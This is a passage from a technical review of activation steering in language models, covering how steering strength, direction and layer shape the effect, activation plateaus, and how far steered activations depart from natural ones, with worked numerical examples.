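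Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They gave the model up to 128 examples and steered it at various strengths. For strengths left out of the fitting, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the equation describes averages over many prompts and fits individual results less well. The team limited the main analysis to strengths at which behaviour kept changing in one direction, which it stopped doing at larger strengths. That range was −3 to 3 for three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

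### Equal slopes and different turning points

In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the usable range differed by a factor of two between behaviours in a single model. There is even less reason to expect the same range in two models, and their ranges can differ even if their slopes match near zero strength. We can see this in Xu and colleagues' formula by keeping the illustrative values from the table, with p = 1/2, and giving a second model L = 1 instead of L = 16.

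| α | Preference, L = 16 | Preference, L = 1 | Competence, L = 16 | Competence, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −1.03 |

At α = 0.2 the models are nearly indistinguishable. At α = 4 the first has three times the preference of the second and is still fairly competent, while the second has lost most of its competence and has only a small gain in preference. The slope at zero depends on s, but the turning point depends on L and p, which the slope does not constrain. This holds even if the formula is wrong, because the slope of a curve at one point doesn't determine where the curve will bend. Some directions also have an activation plateau around zero, and we learn even less from testing those with a weak push.

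Slopes do seem to carry over between models to some extent. Tan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average response for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and called its slope steerability. They measured it for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using native vectors in each. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, or 0.59 when they changed the instructions in the prompt. Behaviours that are easy to steer in one model therefore tend to be easy to steer in the other, despite differences in size, architecture and training data. This is evidence that models have something relevant to steering in common. But the correlation compares only the order of the slopes within a modest range of strengths, so it doesn't show where either model's curve turns.

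### How much strength and how large an effect

When a steering vector has a weaker effect in a new setting, it may need more strength to produce the same effect, or its maximum effect may be smaller. Pharmacologists make the same distinction between a drug's potency, which is measured by the dose needed for half the maximum effect, and its efficacy, which is the maximum effect.

Comparing two models at a single steering strength cannot show whether the target model needs a stronger vector or has a lower maximum effect. Suppose a vector of strength α has an effect of Mα²/(α² + K²), where M is the maximum effect and K is the strength that gives half of it. The source model has M = 1 and K = 2. One target model has the same M but needs twice the strength (K = 4), and another has the same K but a lower maximum (M = 0.4). At α = 2, the effect is 0.5 in the source model and 0.2 in both target models.

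| | Effect at α = 2 | Share of source | Effect at α = 8 | Share of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | | 0.94 | |
| Target with K = 4 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.80 | 85% |
| Target with M = 0.4 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.38 | 40% |

At α = 2, both targets show 40% of the original effect. Increasing α recovers most of the missing effect in the first target but does not increase the effect in the second.

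In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) compared steering the same model in ordinary chat and as an agent that calls tools over several turns. He found that whether steering appeared to have more or less effect in the agent depended on the steering strength. The usual measure is a gain ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. Pinto measured whole response curves and computed this ratio at many strengths. In all five combinations of model and vector that he could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For one vector in Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 10 down to 0.84.

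The ratio can also be similar in two models whose potency changed in opposite directions. The strength needed for half the effect rose from 4.8 to 5.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 33 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the ratio was 1.00 at one strength in the Llama model and 1.04 at another in the Qwen model. The fitted maximum effects in chat and agent settings were within 0.013 of each other, so most of the difference was in potency. The Llama result is the only clear rise among the combinations Pinto accepted, and it loses statistical significance under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. The problem with the ratio remains without that result, because the ratio still crosses 1 in the other four combinations.

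Measuring the effect across a range of strengths can also mislead if the output becomes incoherent at high strengths. With one vector in OLMo-2-7B, the effect in the agent setting reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43 because the output had become incoherent. The fitted curve placed the half-effect point at 37, where the effect was already falling, so the agent seemed to need far more strength than the chat model. The strength at which the effect first passed one half suggested that the agent needed less. Pinto excluded the case. A response curve needs a coherence check at every strength, which is also a reason to compare vectors at a fixed side effect.

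### Averages and individual inputs

Almost every curve so far is an average over many inputs, and very different responses can have the same average. An average slope of 0.8 could mean that every input has a slope of 0.8, or that 60% have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1. In the second case, the vector pushes 40% of inputs away from the intended behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that such mixtures are common. For several behaviours, the slopes of individual inputs formed two clusters, and in some cases one cluster was negative.

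Answer labels explain part of the variation. The same vector often worked better when the intended answer was labelled "Yes" rather than "No", or with one letter rather than the other, even though the team had balanced these labels when making the vectors. Which label helped depended on the behaviour. The labels left much of the variation unexplained.

Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied whether the activations used to compute a steering vector can predict how reliably it will work. He computed vectors for 36 of the same behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and counted the inputs on which steering moved the model the wrong way. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs of prompts pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour overlapped little along the vector.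 If the differences point in dissimilar directions, their average may be a poor match for most of the pairs. Both properties can be measured before the vector is used.

Braun also raises the possibility that inputs need very different strengths. If ten inputs each switched abruptly from "no" to "yes", the first at α = 0.3, the second at 0.6 and so on up to 3, their average (counting "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1) would rise steadily from 0 to 1, even though no single input changed gradually. Something like this could partly explain why Bigelow and colleagues' equation fits averages better than raw data.

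*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the measured preference, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. Matching average effects at each strength are therefore not enough to show that a vector transfers to another model, because the vector could succeed on different inputs in the two models.

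### Strength relative to activation length

These comparisons need a common scale for strength, which α alone does not provide. A useful measure is the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation. If the two are at right angles, adding a vector 12% as long as the activation turns the activation by about 7 degrees. A vector of equal length turns it by 45 degrees, and one four times as long turns it by 76. Normalisation removes most information about length before the next layer processes the activation, so the added vector affects that layer mainly by changing the activation's direction.

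Activations differ greatly in length between layers and between model families, so a fixed α can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deal with this by scaling the push to each token's own activation:

h becomes h + c‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and c is the length of the push as a fraction of it.

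In Pinto's measurements, the strength needed for half the effect in chat ranged from 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B, a factor of 479. Dividing each strength by the typical length of the model's activations reduced the factor to about 22, or to only 2.7 without Gemma-3-12B. This relative strength was therefore a decent common scale for most of the models, but not for Gemma-3-12B. It also failed to explain the differences between the chat and agent settings. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in all five cases Pinto checked, which should have made a given α more powerful, yet steering the Llama model took more strength there.

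## How the effect depends on direction and layer

A response curve describes one steering vector at one layer. In the same model, an equally strong vector in another direction, or at another layer, may have no effect. Much of this variation arises because later layers shrink some changes and enlarge others.

### Activation plateaus

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one natural activation to another. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, they recorded the activations A and B at the last word. They then replaced A with

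A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved. In Qwen2-0.5B it barely moved at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then barely moved again. When the two prompts meant nearly the same thing (a cloud of "mist" or a cloud of "dust"), it moved at a steady rate instead.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, while other researchers call them activation plateaus. Training produces them, since untrained networks gave nearly straight lines. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became steeper as training went on, and it was steeper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models. The team saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using a different kind of push, so the result may depend on the method.

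Artificial activations have weaker plateaus than natural ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) made artificial activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the simple version, they replaced each direction in a natural activation with another that occurs about as often. In the careful version, they also preserved the angles between the strongest direction and the rest. They then pushed natural and artificial activations towards random points until the output had changed by a fixed amount. The natural activations had to be pushed further than either kind of artificial activation.

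The imitations did better as targets. When the team pushed one natural activation towards another, the output changed fastest after 41 steps on average. The average was 43 steps for careful imitations, 50 for simple ones and 52 for random points. The simple imitations were also further away, which explains part of their delay. A vector that points towards something realistic can therefore have a strong effect even if the activation it produces is less robust than a natural one.

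In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe plateaus as basins, where later layers draw nearby activations together inside a basin and spread them apart at its edge. They argue that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. When they moved only the activation at the first position of a reply into the refusal basin, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to explain why the sky is blue.

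They also used the idea to choose steering strengths. Adding a vector from English towards Chinese at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B usually makes the next token Chinese. For each activation, they chose the strength that would place it at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text, this reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens to 6.6%, from 8.2% with a single strength tuned on Wikipedia. The gain is modest, but it fits the idea that the edge lies at a different distance for each input.

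### Which directions break a plateau

A plateau can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. To compare directions fairly, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations instead of adding vectors to them, so that the length stayed constant. If a is the activation and d is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the rotated activation is

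a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

In their main experiment, they rotated the layer-2 activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each of 30 short web texts and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation angle θ at which the median movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement the weaker direction could produce, so that both directions could reach it.

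They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. A mixture of "wealth" and "gender", for example, made the model continue a story with someone who was both poor and female. To the plateau-breaking angles of the mixtures they fitted the equation

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles for the two directions alone and θ is the angle for the mixture. Each bracket gives one component of the push as a share of what that direction would need by itself. The exponent p determines how the two shares combine.

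Take an even mixture (φ = 45°) of two directions that both break the plateau at θ₀. The equation then reduces to

sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₀

If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, the results are:

| p | Factor | Angle for the even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 1.05 | 31.5° |
| 3 | 1.12 | 34.1° |
| Infinite | 1.41 | 45.0° |

At p = 2, the mixture is exactly as effective as either direction alone. When p is above 2, the network is less sensitive to the mixture than to either direction alone. When p is infinite, each direction has its own threshold, and the plateau ends only when the component along one of them reaches its threshold.

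Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions, which are differences of means like most steering vectors, for concepts such as gender, tense and various languages. The median exponent p over 318 pairs was 2.30. It was 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, 2.02 for random directions and 1.97 for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For the most demanding control, they averaged the differences between randomly paired natural activations. These averages resemble contrastive directions except that they have no concept in common, and their median p was also 2.02. The exponent for contrastive directions stayed above 2 in all six models, each from a different family. In Gemma-2-9B, it fell steadily to 2 as they rotated the directions towards random ones.

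Their explanation starts from superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then have to overlap, so each active feature also produces small components along the directions of others. To compute with such features, a network needs to suppress these components without suppressing the features themselves, which they call feature-specific error correction. An exponent of 2 could not achieve this, because the response would then depend on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions. That is too few to favour every feature over mixtures of features.

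The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. The authors note that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to the data manifold. In preliminary searches, they also found that a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature. However, the exponent of 2.3 may understate the effect. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, but fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to them. Contrastive vectors could easily be that far from the true features.

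For someone choosing a steering vector, the 5% penalty on mixtures probably matters much less than the differences between individual directions. The team used KL divergence to measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities, and it was about 70 times as large for the most responsive direction as for the least responsive. The exponent does not reflect this range, because dividing by sin θ₁ and sin θ₂ removes it from the equation.

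### Why an early push differs from a late one

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, repeated the interpolation experiment in GPT-2 Large while varying both the layer they changed and the layer they measured. Each additional layer between the two made the plateaus flatter and the jump steeper. When the number of layers in between was fixed, the effect was stronger in earlier layers.

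The plateaus were traced to the feedforward blocks in each layer, which process each token position separately. Holding the output of these blocks constant removed the plateaus, but doing the same to attention, which moves information between positions, changed little. A version of the model without normalisation gave almost identical response curves, so normalisation does not seem necessary for plateaus near zero, though it may flatten the curves at extreme strengths.

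An invented example shows how the effect builds up over layers. Suppose an activation lies at position t between two natural activations, at 0 and 1, and each layer changes t to 3t² − 2t³. Each layer then moves the activation towards the nearer natural activation.

| Starting position | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

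A late push passes through one such layer, and the two starting positions stay fairly close together. An early push passes through three, which nearly erase the smaller push and enlarge the bigger one. Steering early can therefore lead to either more correction or more amplification, depending on whether the push crosses the boundary.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed correction between neighbouring layers during ordinary processing. They compared the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. When the researchers increased one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more.

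Of the main directions in a layer's contribution, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need large strengths because it has to exceed what the next layer can cancel, but they did not test this by steering. GPT-2 and Phi models have plateaus but showed no such opposition between neighbouring layers, so this opposition can't be the only cause of plateaus.

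Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured amplification with random pushes 1% as long as the activation. On arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the change in output per unit of push fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then rose to 1,469 at layer 25, the final layer. Activations usually grow longer with depth, so a push of one unit is smaller relative to the activation at later layers, which may account for some of the fall.

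Steering experiments also provide some evidence. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-27B resisted steering more often at layer 22 than at layer 34. The authors suggest, based on their experience with a Llama model, that steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more layers in which to correct it. This is weak support, since they chose the layers partly because resistance was easy to see there.

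### What layer sweeps have found

Researchers usually find a good layer by running a sweep, in which they steer at each layer in turn and compare the results. Billa's sweeps show that the best layer depends on what the vector is for. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector from London towards Paris at layer 22 of 26 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, in the middle, had no effect. However, a refusal vector worked well at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

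Billa explains the difference by how closely the vector lines up with the model's output layer. He applied the output layer directly to activations from earlier layers and scored each concept at each layer by how often this gave the right answer. For facts in Gemma-2-2B, it almost never did in the first two-thirds of the model, and steering there had no effect, although a trained probe could already detect the concepts with over 93% accuracy. Across 24 concepts in each of five models, a concept's highest score at any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well it could be steered. Scores from Gemma-2-2B also predicted which concepts would be steerable in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.88. Like Tan and colleagues' comparison of slopes, this suggests that models share something that affects steering, at least for one-token answers.

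Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried 22 layers and five strengths for each of five behaviours in three models. The best layer often differed between behaviours and between models. They then tested whether the activations used to make the steering vector could predict good layers. For each layer, they projected those activations onto the vector and calculated

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

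where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. A high d′ means that the two groups are well separated. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 97% of the improvement that the full sweep found. The method also worked for free text when they averaged activations over the whole response. When they used only the response's last token, the single layer with the highest d′ gave just 33%.

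This is evidence that natural activations contain some information about steering. However, d′ is measured using contrasting prompts in the model one wants to steer, and it depends on distances, most of which neighbourhood agreement discards.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, found much less support for separation as a guide. They steered five models towards various personality traits and measured the probability of the matching answer, choosing one layer by each of several rules:

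| Model | No steering | Random layer | Best separated layer | Nguyen and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The paper's own rule for choosing a layer favours layers where the differences between paired prompts vary widely. This can rank layers in the opposite order to ranking them by separation. The rule helped most in the Llama model. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the layer with the best separation was worse than not steering, and in Qwen2.5-7B the choice of layer hardly mattered.

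Steering strength may explain some of the conflict. Hundia and colleagues picked the best of five strengths at every layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept α at 1, which amounts to a different relative strength at each layer. Researchers who test layers at only one strength may therefore reject a layer that would have worked well at another.

A sweep over layers finds only the layer that works best on average. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer for an individual input was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using the best layer for each input increased the effect of steering by 55% on average. Some of that gain probably comes from picking the highest of many noisy measurements, so a method that had to choose the layer in advance would likely gain less.

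### Two models with similar neighbourhoods

Plateau widths, privileged directions and the best layer all depend on the downstream network, so similar neighbourhoods do not determine any of them, just as they did not determine the threshold in the invented model B. Real models differ in these respects. Larger models have sharper plateaus, which matters when developing vectors in a small model for use in a large one. Neighbouring layers oppose each other in Llama but not in Phi. Finlayson and colleagues found that in OLMo, and at some layers of Qwen, the point exactly opposite a natural activation also lies in its own small basin. They did not report this for Llama.

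Differences in sensitivity also make errors in a transferred direction harder to judge, because the same cosine similarity can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a transferred vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the native one. If the rest of it points in a direction that has no effect, the vector needs to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strong as the native vector to break the plateau. But if the rest points in a direction that needs only a tenth of the native direction's strength, that component (0.6 of the vector's length) breaks the plateau at 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17 times the native strength. The model's behaviour would then change in some unintended way at a strength far too low to produce the intended effect.

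Contrastive directions had an exponent above 2 in all six models, which is the strongest hint that the models share structure. We would have no reason to expect this if downstream networks were as arbitrary as the invented examples allow. The result suggests that differently trained models protect concept directions in a similar way, which should make a vector for such a concept more likely to have a working counterpart in another model.

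But two models can have the same exponent without sharing a set of directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed directions separately in each model, and their equation divides out how sensitive each one is. Two models could both have p = 2.3 while the gender direction breaks the plateau at 10° in one and at 40° in the other. The exponent also doesn't identify which direction in the target model corresponds to a given direction in the source model. To find out whether two models respond alike, we would have to apply corresponding pushes to both and compare the results direction by direction.

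## Whether steered activations leave the natural distribution, and when that matters

Researchers have to measure how far steered activations depart from natural ones to find out how often steering produces activations that no natural input produces, and every available measure misses some departures. Whether a departure matters is a separate question, since a large one can have little effect on the network and a small one can have a strong effect.

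### Measuring how unnatural an activation is

In thousands of dimensions, the distance from a steered activation to the nearest natural ones can be a very misleading measure of whether it has left the natural distribution. Suppose natural activations consist of 4,096 numbers that vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, plus one more number that is always zero. Two natural activations are typically √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5, apart. Adding 10 to the last number of one of them gives an activation that no natural input produces, but raises its typical distance from the others only to about 91.1.

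The opposite error occurs with the average of all the natural activations. This average lies about 64 from each of them, so by this measure it is more natural than any real activation, although no input produces anything close to it. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

Other measures account for the local shape of the natural activations. One finds the few directions that explain 95% of the variation among a group of neighbouring natural activations, and measures how far the steered activation lies outside the span of those directions. Another writes the steered activation as a weighted sum of its natural neighbours and measures the remainder. The weights must sum to 1 but can be negative, so an activation far beyond its neighbours can still leave no remainder. For example, if two natural activations lie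 at 0 and 1 on a line, a steered activation at 50 is exactly 50 × 1 − 49 × 0. A third measure estimates density by placing a small bump on every natural activation and adding up the bumps. In thousands of dimensions the nearest bump dominates the sum, so the measure largely reduces to the distance to the nearest activation.

Earth mover's distance compares two whole sets of activations. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to carry the activations in one set to turn it into the other:

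EMD = min (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥ_π(i)‖

Here the hᵢ are N natural activations, the ĥ are N steered ones, and the minimum is over every way π of pairing them. Two samples of natural activations never coincide, so the EMD between them is also above zero, and the EMD for steered activations means little without this baseline. Because the EMD is an average, it can also hide rare failures. If 99 out of 100 steered activations match natural ones exactly and the last is 50 units from its match, the EMD is 0.5, the same as if all 100 were 0.5 units away.

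One could also fit a Gaussian distribution to natural activations and calculate how unlikely a steered activation is under it, but this can miss differences that affect how the network processes the activation. Finlayson and colleagues drew artificial activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so they would look typical by this measure. Natural activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. If we were given one activation of each kind and guessed that the one that grew more was natural, we would be right about 96.5% of the time in Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% in a Llama model and 99.7% in OLMo 3 7B, at the layer where the difference was clearest. After several more layers, the artificial activations grew at closer to the natural rate, which fits the idea that later layers correct unusual activations.

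The downstream network can respond to departures from the natural distribution that summary statistics miss, so its response is a useful measure in its own right. However, it must be measured separately in each model.

### How far common interventions move activations

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured departures from the natural distribution for three methods of altering activations. The first, mean-difference patching, is ordinary steering with a difference of means. They used it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to change which entity in a prompt the model links to which attribute. The second replaces each activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search, learns a new set of coordinates for the activations and swaps some of those coordinates between inputs.

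For each method, they compared the altered activations with the natural ones that the alteration was supposed to imitate. In all three cases, the earth mover's distance (EMD) between them was larger than the baseline EMD between two sets of natural activations, even though such methods often produce the intended behaviour with high accuracy. For mean-difference patching, they plotted the layer with the lowest EMD, but noted that the EMD did not necessarily match how far apart the two sets looked in the plots.

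Some departure from the natural distribution is unavoidable. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between activations can leave any convex region except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Adding a steering vector v takes at least some natural activations out of any bounded region, even such a box. If h + v were natural for every natural h, then h + 2v, h + 3v and so on would be natural too, and the region would be unbounded. This argument doesn't show how many activations leave the region.

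### Departures the network ignores

Grant and colleagues separate harmless departures from harmful ones. The simplest harmless departure lies in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero. If W is the weight matrix, h is the activation and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing from there on. More generally, a departure can't affect behaviour if the rest of the network gives the same output with and without it.

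Leaving the natural distribution can also be harmless because the network uses only coarse information from the activation. Suppose two numbers in an activation rise and fall together, so that natural inputs produce (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the network uses only the sign of the second number. Replacing the second number in (3, 3) with the one from (1, 1) gives (3, 1). No natural input produces that combination, but the output is the same as for (3, 3) because 3 and 1 are both positive.

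Whether a departure from the natural distribution is harmless depends on what someone wants to conclude. If a later layer cancels a change, the change can't mislead anyone about the final output, but it can mislead someone studying the layers in between. A departure that is harmless in one model can also become harmful when the vector is moved to another. A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including parts that have no effect on the source model's downstream network. A transfer map may carry those parts into directions that the target model does use.

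### A pathway that opens only under steering

Harmful departures, in Grant and colleagues' account, switch on a hidden pathway: a unit, direction or larger circuit that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. Their example is a small circuit in which an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

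u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means the input belongs to class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The vector from B's average to A's is therefore v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
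| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both, after projection: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding v makes the network classify both class B inputs as class A, but through different units. In case 1, the score comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations, so it would be wrong to infer that the network normally uses u₃ to recognise class A. In case 2, the score comes from u₁, which the network also uses for a natural class A input. The same vector at the same strength can therefore work through an ordinary pathway on one input and, on another, through a pathway that is inactive on all four natural inputs. The output doesn't show which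 pathway was used, because 0.25 and 0.5 are exactly the scores that natural class A inputs receive.

Grant and colleagues then move each steered activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which is the set of all weighted averages of class A activations. Here the hull is the line segment between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). For both steered activations, the nearest point is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is zero, so the flip disappears. They take this as confirmation that the departure caused the flip.

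The conclusion is right for case 1, but the projection is weak evidence for it. No input produces the midpoint, so it is not a natural activation either, and the circuit does not assign it to class A even though it is the average of class A. Every other point on the line gets a positive score, so the projection lands on the only point in the hull where the flip would disappear. The projection also removes the flip in case 2, which does not involve the hidden pathway. Holding u₃ at zero is a cleaner test because the score falls to 0 in case 1 and stays at 0.25 in case 2.

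Most steering vectors point from one average to another, and the average of several natural activations, like the midpoint, can lie in a region where natural inputs never produce activations.

### Changes that appear only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can be active without changing the output at first. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the circuit so that it chooses between three classes, with a number c that stands for the rest of the context:

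A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The circuit outputs the class with the highest score, and A wins a tie with B. Steering in case 1 gives u₃ = 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. If c is 0.5, the circuit outputs A, as intended. If c is 1, it outputs C, a class unrelated to the steering vector. On natural inputs u₃ is zero, so C can win only when c is above 1.25. Tests of the vector only in contexts with c below 0.75 would miss this failure, because steering works in all of them.

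Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. It can't be ruled out completely, because that would require testing every possible context. They therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and testing it in varied contexts.

They also tried to make the departures smaller by training distributed alignment search with a penalty for moving away from the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the EMD without reducing accuracy. In a simulated task, they then learned an intervention on one group of classes and applied it to another. Interventions with larger departures did worse on the new classes, and EMD accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

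This is the most direct evidence that the size of a departure predicts whether an intervention will generalise. However, the simulated activations had only 18 dimensions, and the network was a small classifier. The penalty also pulls activations towards an average, which may be as unnatural as the midpoint in the ReLU circuit. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

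### Steering along a curve

If steering along a straight line takes activations off the manifold, a natural remedy is to steer along a curve that stays on it. Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved steering in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and others about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages, using a closed loop for days and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

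They fitted a second curve to the model's natural outputs, treating each output as a list of probabilities for the possible answers plus one for everything else. If the two curves have the same shape, answers that are far apart along one should be far apart along the other. The correlations were much higher for distances along the activation curve than for straight-line distances:

| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Unnaturalness, along curve | Unnaturalness, straight line |
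|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The last two columns come from steering. For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Unnaturalness is the total distance between these outputs and the curve of natural outputs. It was on average 2.8 times as high for straight lines as for curves.

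Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday changed the most probable answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along straight lines made probability jump between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of some lines, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer.

A perfect circle shows why the jumps occur. With seven days evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line between adjacent days stays at least 0.90 from the centre, so it barely leaves the circle. The line between days three apart passes within 0.22 of the centre, where all seven days are nearly the same distance away, so a small movement there can easily change which day is closest.

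The comparison also helps show whether text gets worse because steering leaves the manifold or because the push is stronger. On the same circle, for two days that are three apart, the midpoint of the straight line is 0.97 from the starting day and the midpoint of the curve is 1.25 from it. The curve moves the activation further at the midpoint but still gives more natural outputs, so the length of the push cannot fully explain why text gets worse.

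Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the reverse by searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve, without constraining the activations to their own natural curve. The paths they found matched the natural activation curve with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

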